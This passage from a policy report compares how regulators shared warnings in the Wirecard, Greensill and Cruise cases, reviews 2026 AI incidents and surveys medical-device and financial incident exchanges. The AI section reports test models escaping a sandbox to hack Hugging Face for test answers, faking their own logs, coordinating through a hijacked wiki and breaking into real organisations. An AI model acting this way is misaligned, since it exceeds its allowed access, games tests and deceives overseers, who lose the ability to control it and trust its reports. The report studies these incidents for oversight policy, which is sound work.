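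A longer delay began on 29 March 2019, when the *Financial Times* questioned the revenue that Wirecard attributed to its partners. Wirecard's shares fell 9%. On 3 April a whistle-blower sent BaFin a complaint with a link to the article. BaFin's whistle-blower unit thought the complaint mainly concerned inside information, so it forwarded the complaint to the teams responsible for company announcements, bank supervision and money laundering. None of them told the accounting team, which discovered the article in October. On 30 October, nearly seven months after the complaint arrived, the accounting team asked FREP to extend its examination to the partner business.

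The accounting team could not have relied on share prices to alert it. Wirecard's shares rose after two further articles in April and May 2019, possibly because the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to invest €900 million in the company. FREP could also have read the articles itself, and ESMA criticised it for paying too little attention to the international press.

BaFin's teams sometimes worked well together. After the *Financial Times* published allegations in late January and early February 2019, the market abuse team opened an investigation and the accounting team requested an examination. The failures therefore came more from uneven attention than from a habit of withholding information.

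### Four causes

The evidence on Wirecard supports four different explanations, which would need different remedies.

| Cause | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal bar | BaFin could not give FREP findings from its market abuse and banking work. The audit body could not report auditors' failings on their own. | The rules are clear, but their effect on the outcome is uncertain. |
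| Misread law | FREP doubted that it had to report during an examination. BaFin may have applied its whistle-blower rule too strictly. | Parliament's research service disagreed with FREP. ESMA only questioned BaFin's reading. |
| Unclear role | BaFin and FREP disagreed about who should act on signs of fraud. FREP misread the short-selling ban. | Both bodies described the disagreement to ESMA. |
| Inattention | The accounting team missed press articles, and other teams did not forward the April 2019 complaint. | The dates are well documented, and no law prevented sharing. |

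Some events had more than one cause. BaFin's secrecy duty may have discouraged it from explaining the short-selling ban, and the June 2020 complaint was subject to both a slow internal review and a consent rule.

BaFin probably lost more time to act through inattention than through any other obstacle. The articles about Wirecard's partners were public and concerned the part of the business where the fraud lay. ESMA put the obstacles in a different order, with the limits on investigating fraud first, the restrictions on exchange between authorities second and the failures inside BaFin third.

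There is a good argument for ESMA's order. Even if FREP had had the articles, it would still have had to rely on managers who were deceiving it. After BaFin did ask FREP to look at the partners, nearly eight months passed before the missing money came to light, and BaFin learned of the false confirmations from EY. ESMA tended to believe that more thorough work by FREP might have exposed the fraud earlier, but could not be certain.

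### The 2017 warnings and the German reform

ESMA had already found several of these weaknesses in a 2017 review, including secrecy rules that hampered the exchange of information between BaFin and FREP. It recommended that BaFin tell FREP about unusual price swings and attacks by short sellers, so that FREP could treat the companies concerned as riskier. Doing this routinely might have prevented the misunderstanding over the short-selling ban.

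The warning had little force. ESMA kept its country report on Germany confidential until 15 July 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed. National authorities must make every effort to follow ESMA's guidelines, but they may declare that they cannot. Since 2014, BaFin had declared that German law prevented it from following two of them. One called for authorities to submit anonymised decisions on companies' accounting errors to a European collection. Because BaFin did not follow it, other countries could not learn from Germany's cases.

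Germany responded to the scandal with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021, which abolished the two-tier system. FREP stopped work at the end of that year, and BaFin now examines accounts itself. The law lets BaFin question third parties and, with a court order, search premises. It also restricts private trading by BaFin's staff, some of whom had traded securities linked to Wirecard while working on market abuse.

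Merging the two tasks ended both the ban on telling FREP and the dispute over which body should deal with fraud. The merger could not by itself prevent inattention, since the most important articles got lost inside BaFin. The Audit Oversight Body also remained separate, so secrecy law still governs what it may tell BaFin. Governments could copy the merger for AI only where two bodies do similar work. They are unlikely to merge a medical regulator with a banking supervisor just because their industries use the same AI model.

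### What the authorities knew about Greensill

Greensill Capital sold supply chain finance, in which a lender pays a company's suppliers early and collects from the company later. Its parent company was Australian, and much of its business was in Britain. It also owned Greensill Bank in Bremen, whose total assets grew from €666 million at the end of 2018 to about €4.5 billion two years later, according to BaFin (2021). The bank had bought large claims on the GFG Alliance, a group of companies run by the metals businessman Sanjeev Gupta. Gupta also owned a British bank, Wyelands.

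Two sets of official documents make it possible to reconstruct who told whom. One is *Nachfragen zu den Vorkommnissen bei der Bremer Greensill Bank AG* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the German government's answer to questions from members of parliament. The other is a set of British parliamentary papers, chiefly the letters printed in the Treasury Committee's *Lessons from Greensill Capital* (2021) and its *Chronology of key events*. In the table, PRA stands for the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

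| Date | What an authority learned or did | Who else heard |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2018 | The PRA saw that Wyelands Bank seemed to be evading limits on lending to GFG companies. | The National Crime Agency in autumn 2019, the Treasury from December 2019 and the Serious Fraud Office in February 2020 |
| 3 March 2020 | The German banks' audit association warned that Greensill Bank depended too heavily on GFG. | BaFin and the German central bank |
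| March 2020 | BaFin described the association's unfinished work to the PRA. | The PRA did not tell the Treasury. |
| May 2020 | BaFin told the PRA that Greensill Bank had reported no material difficulties with GFG. | The PRA did not tell the Treasury. |
| June to September 2020 | BaFin received the association's final report, censured the bank's managers and ordered a forensic audit. | The German finance ministry from 21 August |
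| 30 October 2020 | BaFin gave the PRA more serious information. | The Treasury on 3 November |
| November 2020 | BaFin sent findings about investment funds that might have bought Greensill's loans. | Supervisors in Luxembourg and Liechtenstein |
| January 2021 | BaFin began weekly updates on Greensill Bank. | The European Central Bank |
| 3 March 2021 | BaFin closed Greensill Bank. | The Audit Oversight Body learned of the affair from the *Financial Times*. |

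The audit association examines private banks for their deposit guarantee scheme. It is a private body, as FREP was, yet it warned BaFin before finishing its examination. BaFin had already tightened its supervision in January 2020 after press reports about Greensill. BaFin and the association then kept in regular contact.

BaFin still needed six months to order the forensic audit and a year to close the bank. The Bundesregierung explained that BaFin had to meet a high legal threshold and prepare measures that would survive in court. During that time the association eased its demand that the bank reduce its claims on GFG, because the bank said it could not do so in the pandemic's poor markets. Prompt sharing had let BaFin start early but could not provide the proof it needed. In February 2021 KPMG reported that it could not tell whether the bank had accounted correctly for its GFG claims.

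The information reached Britain in a weaker form. BaFin's message in May repeated what Greensill Bank had reported. The association had meanwhile found that it could not assess whether the bank could bear its risks, because the bank's claims on GFG were too large. Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, wrote to the Treasury Committee that the potential seriousness of Greensill's difficulties began to emerge only in October. His letters mention no message from BaFin between May and 30 October, although BaFin had censured the managers in July and ordered the forensic audit in September. BaFin might have told the PRA sooner without any change in the law.

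### Poor sharing or missing powers?

The British dispute is mostly about what the Bank of England should have told the Treasury in the spring of 2020. Greensill applied on 20 March for access to the Bank's emergency loan scheme for companies, and the former prime minister David Cameron was lobbying for it. Charles Roxburgh, a senior Treasury official, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank had information from a foreign regulator about weak controls and did not share it at the time. In conclusions published in July 2021, the committee found the Bank "may have missed an opportunity".

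Woods disagreed. He told the Treasury Committee that the March information was preliminary, and that one of his directors had written to BaFin to learn more. He said the reply in May was so mild that PRA staff would not normally have considered whether to pass it on. This is a reasonable account of how a bank supervisor sorts information, but the Treasury was deciding whether to extend public support to Greensill, and even a weak warning could have been relevant to that decision. The Treasury refused Greensill access to the scheme anyway, so the PRA's silence did not change the outcome.

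A second information-sharing gap may have cost more. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, allowed Greensill to make government-guaranteed loans. The Treasury had told the business ministry what the Bank of England knew about Wyelands and GFG, but the ministry apparently did not tell the British Business Bank. The committee did not decide whether officials had missed a chance to prevent the guarantees as a result.

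Rishi Sunak, then the finance minister, wrote to the Treasury Committee that the secrecy provisions of the Financial Services and Markets Act had not stopped the Treasury from sharing the relevant information. His statement covers what the Treasury told the ministry, but leaves open whether the ministry could lawfully have told the British Business Bank, since the Act also binds people who receive confidential information indirectly. The committee had asked the Treasury to review the Act's gateways for sharing such information. Sunak replied that tight limits on passing it on help firms and regulators to speak openly.

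The Public Accounts Committee's *British Business Bank's due diligence on Greensill Capital "woefully inadequate"* blames a lack of information-sharing across government. But the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, also said that the British Business Bank "only had to read the papers" to find serious questions about Greensill. Some useful warnings were public, as they were with Wirecard.

Other problems would have remained even if every authority had shared all it knew. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervised Greensill's main British company, like about 875 other firms, only for compliance with money laundering rules, according to the FCA's *Greensill Capital* (2021). Most of the company's business fell outside the FCA's remit. Greensill's securities arm operated under the licence of another firm, Mirabella, which was responsible for overseeing it. The Prudential Regulation Authority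 had no role in supervising any Greensill company.

BaFin could supervise the bank but had trouble supervising the wider group. In 2016 it considered requiring the bank to manage its risks jointly with its British sister company. Greensill then announced a reorganisation that would place the bank directly under the Australian parent, and BaFin concluded that it no longer had a legal basis for the requirement. It considered the requirement again in September 2020 and opened a formal hearing on 19 February 2021, 12 days before it closed the bank. The usual checks on listed companies' accounts did not apply either, because Greensill was not listed.

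A gap in supervision does not always require new regulation. According to the UK Parliament, the Treasury Committee wanted reform of the arrangement under which Greensill's securities arm had operated but saw no need to regulate supply chain finance itself. For AI, too, a regulator may lack information because nobody has the power to collect it, in which case authorities would have nothing to share through a new gateway.

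### The Australian side

Australia's part in the affair is harder to reconstruct. Greensill Bank depended on credit insurance, and since 2015 the audit association had required full cover for the supply chain debts the bank bought. In July 2020 Bond & Credit Company, an underwriter in Sydney, dismissed one of its managers, Greg Brereton. It then decided not to renew policies covering billions of dollars of Greensill's loans, according to Insurance Journal (2021), and the loss of cover helped cause Greensill's collapse.

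The British and German documents do not establish when the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers in Australia, learned that the cover was ending, or whether it warned BaFin. The published part of the German government's answer mentions no contact with the Australian regulator. There may have been none, or the government may have described it in the classified part.

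The companies may also have given BaFin misleading information. The insurer IAG alleged in court that Brereton supplied a letter in April 2019 for Greensill to show BaFin (Insurance Business, *IAG alleges Greensill "deliberately" hid insurance deal for lower capital requirements*). According to IAG, a side agreement obliged Greensill's parent to fund any claim by its own bank. People familiar with the matter said BaFin saw the letter but nobody disclosed such an agreement. If the allegation is true, an Australian authority with access to the underwriter's files would have been better placed than BaFin to discover the side agreement.

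Of the four causes found at Wirecard, the Greensill documents most clearly support inattention, or at least a high threshold for passing information on. They contain no proven case in which secrecy law stopped one authority from warning another. The business ministry's silence towards the British Business Bank is the most likely example. It is also unclear why nobody told the Audit Oversight Body. Greensill Bank's auditor had approved its accounts every year, and BaFin knew by early February 2021 that KPMG could not confirm an important part of them, yet the audit body learned of the affair from a newspaper a month later.

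### Hindsight, redactions and missing successes

Hindsight makes it easier to see which warnings mattered. ESMA's reviewers challenged one another about this bias but admitted that they could not remove the risk of it. Wirecard was much less prominent in 2015, and a critical blog post followed by a 4% fall in its shares may not have looked unusual. A fair test would count the similar articles about honest companies that BaFin was right to ignore, but the review contains no such count.

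Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about how it affected these cases. The Audit Oversight Body refused to discuss Wirecard with ESMA, and the published review blacks out the number of tips that the audit body had given FREP. Because of the pandemic, the reviewers could not inspect files in person and saw some documents only on a screen. The German government classified parts of its answers on Greensill, and the FCA withheld details to protect its investigations. The public evidence comes largely from authorities defending their own conduct, and the missing information could make them look better or worse.

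Both inquiries began because a company had failed. ESMA cautioned that the weaknesses it found in the Wirecard case might matter less in other cases, which it had not examined. The German government stated that tips from the banks' audit association had regularly led BaFin to act against other troubled banks. It did not name those banks because BaFin was still dealing with them. When such a warning leads a supervisor to rescue a bank in time, there is seldom a public inquiry to record it.

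## What AI incidents show about who was told

Nobody has yet reconstructed the warnings about an AI incident message by message, as investigators did for Wirecard and Greensill, so the record consists mainly of what developers have published and what officials have told legislators and journalists. The fullest record is of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Authorities in Europe and the United States learned of the break-in within days, mostly from OpenAI.

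### How two companies traced the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. The models escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment), inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

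Hugging Face stopped the intruder without knowing whose it was. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it had also reported the attack to law enforcement agencies. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the AI agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and they connected the parts as soon as they compared them.

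OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. By 26 May, agents in training had used a flaw in an internal software server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this forbidden access around that time. A security alert followed on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

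OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. These signals were near misses of a kind that reporting laws generally don't cover. Reporting to an authority on 5 July would have given only three days' warning of the next escape, probably too little to make a difference, whereas reporting in late May would have given six weeks.

### Who told whom

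Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI worked out its models' role on 20 July and announced it on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), so the Commission probably heard within about a day of the discovery. A person familiar with the matter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI also briefed the Trump administration before the announcement.

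It is less clear which American agencies were told. A White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had notified federal authorities. OpenAI told Bloomberg in a statement that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

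California's legislature held a hearing on the incidents on 10 August. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), is the best public source on the state's role. John Lindsay of OpenAI testified that the company had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with CAISI, the British institute and others.

| Date in 2026 | Who heard | From whom | Duty to tell them | Source |
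|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | JFrog, about the software flaw only | OpenAI | None identified | OpenAI |
| By 16 July | Law enforcement agencies | Hugging Face | Not stated | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI |
| 20 or 21 July | European Commission | OpenAI | Disputed | Foo |
| By 21 July | Trump administration | OpenAI | None in federal law | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
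| 21 July | The public, apparently including California's officials | OpenAI | None identified | OpenAI |
| From late July | Owners of other services whose accounts the agents used | OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI |
| By 10 August | CAISI and the British institute, about lessons for testing | OpenAI | None identified | CalMatters |

Data protection law may also have required the organisation responsible for the data to notify the data protection authority. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a break-in can be a reportable breach of personal data under British and EU law even if no human carried it out. Lindsay testified that OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data, so this duty may not have arisen.

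No public account shows one authority passing confidential information about the incident to another. The closest American evidence is testimony from Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, who told the hearing that the state's cybersecurity centre was "in direct coordination" with CISA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. He did not say what those agencies had told the centre, or whether the centre had told them anything about OpenAI.

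The authorities may well have exchanged information confidentially, since officials have good reasons not to announce such exchanges. But only OpenAI knew what it had told each authority. Unless the authorities compared their briefings, none of them could notice that another had been told something it had not, even if every briefing was honest.

### Why California received no report

Snow told the hearing that the break-in had not met the reporting threshold in Senate Bill 53. Since nobody was hurt, Arnold and Llerena thought only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply. They doubted that the break-in showed the increase in catastrophic risk that this category requires, and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

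KQED gives a different reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking inside a closed environment. Their reading seems closer to the law's wording, and under it a developer can't avoid reporting merely because an incident began during a test.

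A report by the research organisation METR, published after Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, strengthens the case that deception occurred. According to Mission Local's summary, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. California's position has not changed. A spokesperson for the state's emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

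OpenAI did not have to file a report, so the emergency office had none to share under the provision that lets it pass reports to other state agencies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation. He can look into conduct that the emergency office had no right to be told about, but he must first gather facts that a report might have supplied.

Seven months after the law took effect, a legislator asked Snow whether his office had received any reports through its new portal. He replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether it had received any reports. He also said that it was still setting up procedures to bring the right agencies together when a report came in.

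Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan suggested that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than a report under the law would have been. She may be right, since the law requires little detail. But a company decides what a voluntary account covers. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another research group, access only to information about events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew. An attorney general would want answers on both points. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

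### Did EU law require the notice?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell the Commission about the break-in. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

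The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Nobody intended the Hugging Face break-in as a real-world test, but it had real effects. MLex reported in September 2026 that it was unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes. Bastians and Herbosch think OpenAI had to report the incident. The dispute was still open in mid-October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

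The argument from the exemption is weaker because, according to the technical report, a second model that OpenAI had released, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Agents running on it executed code on one of Hugging Face's production servers and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. If the duty to report covers released models wherever they run, those acts could trigger it even without the prototype's involvement. OpenAI could answer that it had changed the model's safeguards for the test and that the harm was too slight to count as a serious incident.

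The law therefore does not fully explain why OpenAI told the Commission directly but apparently did not tell California. OpenAI told the Commission even though its duty to do so was in doubt, and it was free to tell California too. The Commission was about to gain the power to fine developers on 2 August, which may have made early disclosure seem prudent. OpenAI has not publicly given that as its reason.

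In a second case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring of 2026 and left each other messages there, about 18,000 posts in all. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Commission later acknowledged receiving an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

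The Commission's spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it promptly or only after the researchers had exposed the episode. The public also does not know which duty OpenAI filed it under, or whether the Commission informed any German authority.

### The Commission's information requests

The Commission soon followed its informal conversations with formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the first went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in August, and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. By 9 October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

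The AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which takes this from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Voluntary notice had alerted the Commission quickly, but the Commission needed its legal powers to pursue the details.

In November Uuk summarised a report on what the Commission wanted to know:

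- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices;
- what they knew about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission was assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

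National authorities might have helped establish where the EU was affected. A cybersecurity agency may know of a strange intrusion without knowing that an AI agent caused it, much as Hugging Face did in mid-July. The Commission may have asked national authorities privately, but the published account mentions only questions to the companies.

Two meetings in November are the closest thing to evidence that the Commission shared what it had learned. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of technological developments, including incidents. Two days later the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, also discussed such an overview. The forum includes companies and campaign groups, so its overview presumably contained only information that could be shared with outsiders. It is not public whether the member states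 were told more.

The United States had even less in place. The White House's plan for overseeing advanced models included no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Officials showed companies the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let them photograph it.

### Anthropic's tests, and tests by public bodies

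OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the California hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic published the cases on 30 July, according to the hearing's briefing paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

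Anthropic's models could reach the internet because the outside company that ran the tests had left a connection open, not because they had escaped from anything. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. They broke into three organisations whose names were very similar to those of the invented targets. Guru described a miscommunication between Anthropic and its contractor. Anthropic stopped the tests, told the organisations and asked an outside group to review the evidence.

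OpenAI's announcement is the clearest public example in AI of news about one incident changing what another company did. Within nine days, a competitor had searched its records and published three incidents of its own, without needing an authority to forward the news. A confidential notice to the Commission or the White House would probably not have prompted that search unless officials had passed the warning on. Authorities that hold such a notice therefore have a reason to publish at least a general warning.

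When an Anthropic model filed visa applications on a State Department website, the organisation affected was, unlike in the other incidents, part of the government. The department had the unfinished forms, and Anthropic had the logs that explained them. If someone had matched the first forms to the logs in May, Anthropic might have stopped the model from filing more in August. But a handful of incomplete applications may have looked like ordinary mistakes to an official.

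Public bodies also run similar tests. The British institute found cheating in its own cyber evaluations, so it did not depend on a developer to notice or admit it. An institute can also compare models from several companies, which a single company cannot easily do. If it finds the same behaviour in all of them, it may be able to warn regulators without singling out one developer.

But the American state laws and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models place reporting duties on developers, which makes them a poor fit for public testers. If a model escaped a public testing institute's sandbox and damaged a hospital's computers, those laws would not clearly require the institute to tell anyone. The developer might have to report the incident, but it would first need to learn of it from the institute.

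The institute would then be the government's expert on an accident it had caused. It would have the same motive as a company to keep quiet, and its agreement with the developer might give it an excuse. Data protection law is better suited to this case, because the hospital would have to report a serious leak of patient data whoever ran the test. A reporting rule for AI could likewise cover whoever operates the model, including a public body and its contractors.

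Institutes can also use incident information in their own work. OpenAI shared lessons with CAISI and the British institute about how to contain a model during a test, which were relevant to both because they have sandboxes to secure. But they received this information as fellow testers, and may not have received the facts a regulator would need to judge OpenAI's conduct.

### The Cruise collision

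A 2023 case shows what can happen when authorities do talk to each other. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had licensed the taxi to operate without a human driver. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order of 24 October 2023, the video that Cruise showed them ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement only from another government agency, which the order does not name. It asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless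 operation, finding that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report is somewhat more favorable to the company. The firm concluded that employees had meant to show officials the whole video and relied on it to show what had happened, but that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. It found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive regulators, but it did find that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings and that those who met the DMV did not point it out. In both accounts, the DMV left the meeting without learning about the dragging, which was the most important fact.

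The other agency gave the DMV a clue, and the DMV then used its own powers to get the evidence. The European Court of Justice allowed this division of labour in the Spanish banks case. The clue was also easy to check, because a video shows whether a car moved, so the DMV didn't have to trust the other agency's judgement about how dangerous Cruise's cars were.

Without the conversation, the DMV might still have heard about the dragging from another source within weeks, since several agencies were looking into the crash. But driverless taxis were carrying passengers in the meantime, so even a few weeks could have mattered. The federal road safety regulator also penalised Cruise, which agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.

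### What made the difference

Of these cases, only the Cruise case provides public evidence that one authority's information changed another's decision. Several conditions made that easier. The agencies were dealing with one crash on a public street, so each could tell that the other might have relevant information. The DMV could demand the video and withdraw a permit. Cruise had also briefed officials separately about the same few seconds, so they had accounts to compare.

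Some of these conditions held for the authorities that OpenAI briefed. They knew about the same incident, and by August the Commission could demand documents. They could have compared what OpenAI had told each of them, for instance about the warning signs in May and June. If they did, no public decision shows the result. The Commission sent its questions to the companies and was still assessing the replies in December.

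The comparison is limited because a robotaxi is one product whose maker was already known to its regulators, while a general-purpose model can cause trouble where no regulator knows it is in use. The Cruise exchange is also public only because the DMV mentioned it in a suspension order, which would not have existed if the other agency's information had reassured the DMV.

The AI cases are an even narrower sample. Developers disclosed most of them, and outside researchers found the wiki. KQED cautions that other developers may have had such incidents without disclosing them. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, want Congress to ask each company how often its internal models exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those events it disclosed to any government body.

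## Records of incident exchange systems in other fields

The public record contains almost no cases of one authority warning another about an AI failure. By contrast, medical device regulators and financial supervisors routinely exchange incident information, and the United States has collected confidential aviation incident reports since 1975. The operators of these systems have published their rules and some figures on use, but much less about what recipients did with the information.

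### Medical device regulators

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) runs an exchange in which a national regulator can warn its counterparts abroad about a device, which may be software. Under the current rules, in IMDRF's *Medical Devices* (2025), regulators can use the exchange only for concerns that have not yet led to a recall or another corrective action by the manufacturer. A regulator can therefore share a concern while it still only suspects a problem.

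It can send a report in three situations:

- An event has caused, or is highly likely to cause, a serious public health threat that nobody anticipated. Near misses count if a repeat could kill or seriously injure someone.
- A device fails significantly more often than the manufacturer's file shows, or than similar devices do, and the failures pose a serious threat.
- The regulator wants to share or request information about a serious threat that may affect other countries, including weaknesses in a manufacturer's quality control.

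A single incident does not qualify unless it has clear implications for public health. The sender doesn't need to know the cause. In one of IMDRF's examples, patients suffer blocked blood vessels after surgeons seal the gut with a device that delivers fibrin, a clotting protein. The regulator can't tell whether the device or the drug caused the blockages, so it asks the other regulators what they have seen.

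Twenty-six countries and the European Commission take part in the exchange. The sender decides whether a report is confidential. It sends confidential reports itself, and only to participants with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. The secretariat, which rotates among the regulators, emails non-confidential reports to all participants. Nobody may publish the contents of even a non-confidential report without the sender's explicit permission, and no report may identify a patient.

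A recipient may use the report to assess the risk, but it needs the sender's agreement before contacting the manufacturer. This is stricter than the rule in the Spanish banks case, where an authority could follow up a clue without the sender's consent. The restriction helps protect the sender's investigation, which a premature call could disrupt. But if the sender refuses, the recipient cannot raise the warning with the company that knows most about the device.

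Two-party arrangements are cumbersome for a group this size, because 27 participants would need 351 of them if each needed a separate one with every other. EU members can probably rely on EU law among themselves, but the rest have to negotiate. Roche (2016), in *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Programme*, reported that all participants found the exchange useful but that having too few arrangements restricted what they could send. Securities regulators avoided this problem by signing one memorandum that covers them all.

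Six months later Roche gave figures for the first year after a relaunch in October 2015. Regulators had issued 26 reports, of which eight, all from the pilot phase, did not meet the criteria. Non-EU countries sent 56% of the valid reports and marked 80% of theirs confidential, while 56% of all circulated reports were confidential. These percentages imply that eight of the ten non-EU reports were confidential, compared with two of the eight from the EU. A regulator with few confidentiality arrangements would have missed most of the non-EU reports.

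The exchange, which began in 1999 under an earlier organisation, used to be much busier. In *Revision of the NCAR Exchange Program*, Demade (2012) put the traffic at about 250 reports a year among 29 participants, and Demade (2013) raised the figure to about 280. In a presentation, Hansson (2017) reported that regulators issued 38 reports and exchanged 29 in the two years after the relaunch. The exchanged reports amount to about 15 a year, or about a twentieth of the earlier number.

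The fall may have had causes other than greater secrecy among regulators. The older exchange also carried news of recalls, which many regulators publish anyway, and the relaunch limited participation and tightened the criteria. A smaller number of reports about unresolved dangers may be more useful than hundreds of recall notices. Still, Demade had found participants frustrated that so few regulators used even the older, looser exchange, and that some of the most important ones contributed little.

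An evaluation that Hansson summarised found the exchange "largely satisfying for current participants". His summary gives no count of recalls, inspections or other decisions that followed from a report. Such a count should be possible, because under the rules a regulator that takes measures against a manufacturer over a critical issue is supposed to tell all participants through the secretariat. The secretariat publishes statistics but does not assess reports or propose action.

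This exchange could help with the fictional triage tool, but only among device regulators. A regulator that suspected the tool could ask its counterparts abroad whether hospitals there had seen patients arrive late after long conversations, and the standard form has a space for the software version. A banking supervisor or a safety institute would not see the question.

### Technology failures at financial firms

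Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms to report major failures of their information technology. A firm decides whether a failure is major by checking it against set thresholds, such as those for how long a service was down and how many clients the failure affected.

The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the first year's figures. It was published by the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that coordinate national supervisors of banking, markets and insurance. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report, with the root cause, is due within a month of the fuller one.

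The national supervisor must then send the details to the three EU bodies and the European Central Bank, which can alert supervisors in other countries. Article 19 of the act also provides for copies to go to cybersecurity authorities and the authorities that wind up failing banks, so some reports reach authorities with different mandates. All recipients are bound by professional secrecy, and the annual report gives only anonymous totals. The supervisor cannot decide whether to share based on its own interests, the choice that leads to information being withheld in the formal models.

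Firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025. About a third affected more than one country, and about 8% affected more than ten. Outside suppliers or other third parties were the source of 29%.

Each affected firm has to report, so a single fault can produce many reports. On 27 February 2025 a hardware failure stopped T2, a payment system run by the euro area's central banks, for about ten hours, and reports from firms rose that month. Supervisors received reports from affected firms about a problem the central banks had caused. Requiring affected firms to report could also reveal an accident at a public AI testing institute.

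Repeated reports also help to identify a common cause, provided they name the supplier. Financial firms must list their contracts with technology suppliers in a register, which the European Supervisory Authorities plan to link more closely to the incident reports. In the fictional case, the banking supervisor might learn from the register who supplied the AI adviser, but perhaps not which model it runs on.

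However, the supervisor might never receive a report that would prompt it to investigate. The act defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems. If an adviser stops warning savers while every computer runs normally, that probably doesn't count as an incident. Nobody would then have to report the failure, so a duty to forward reports wouldn't help.

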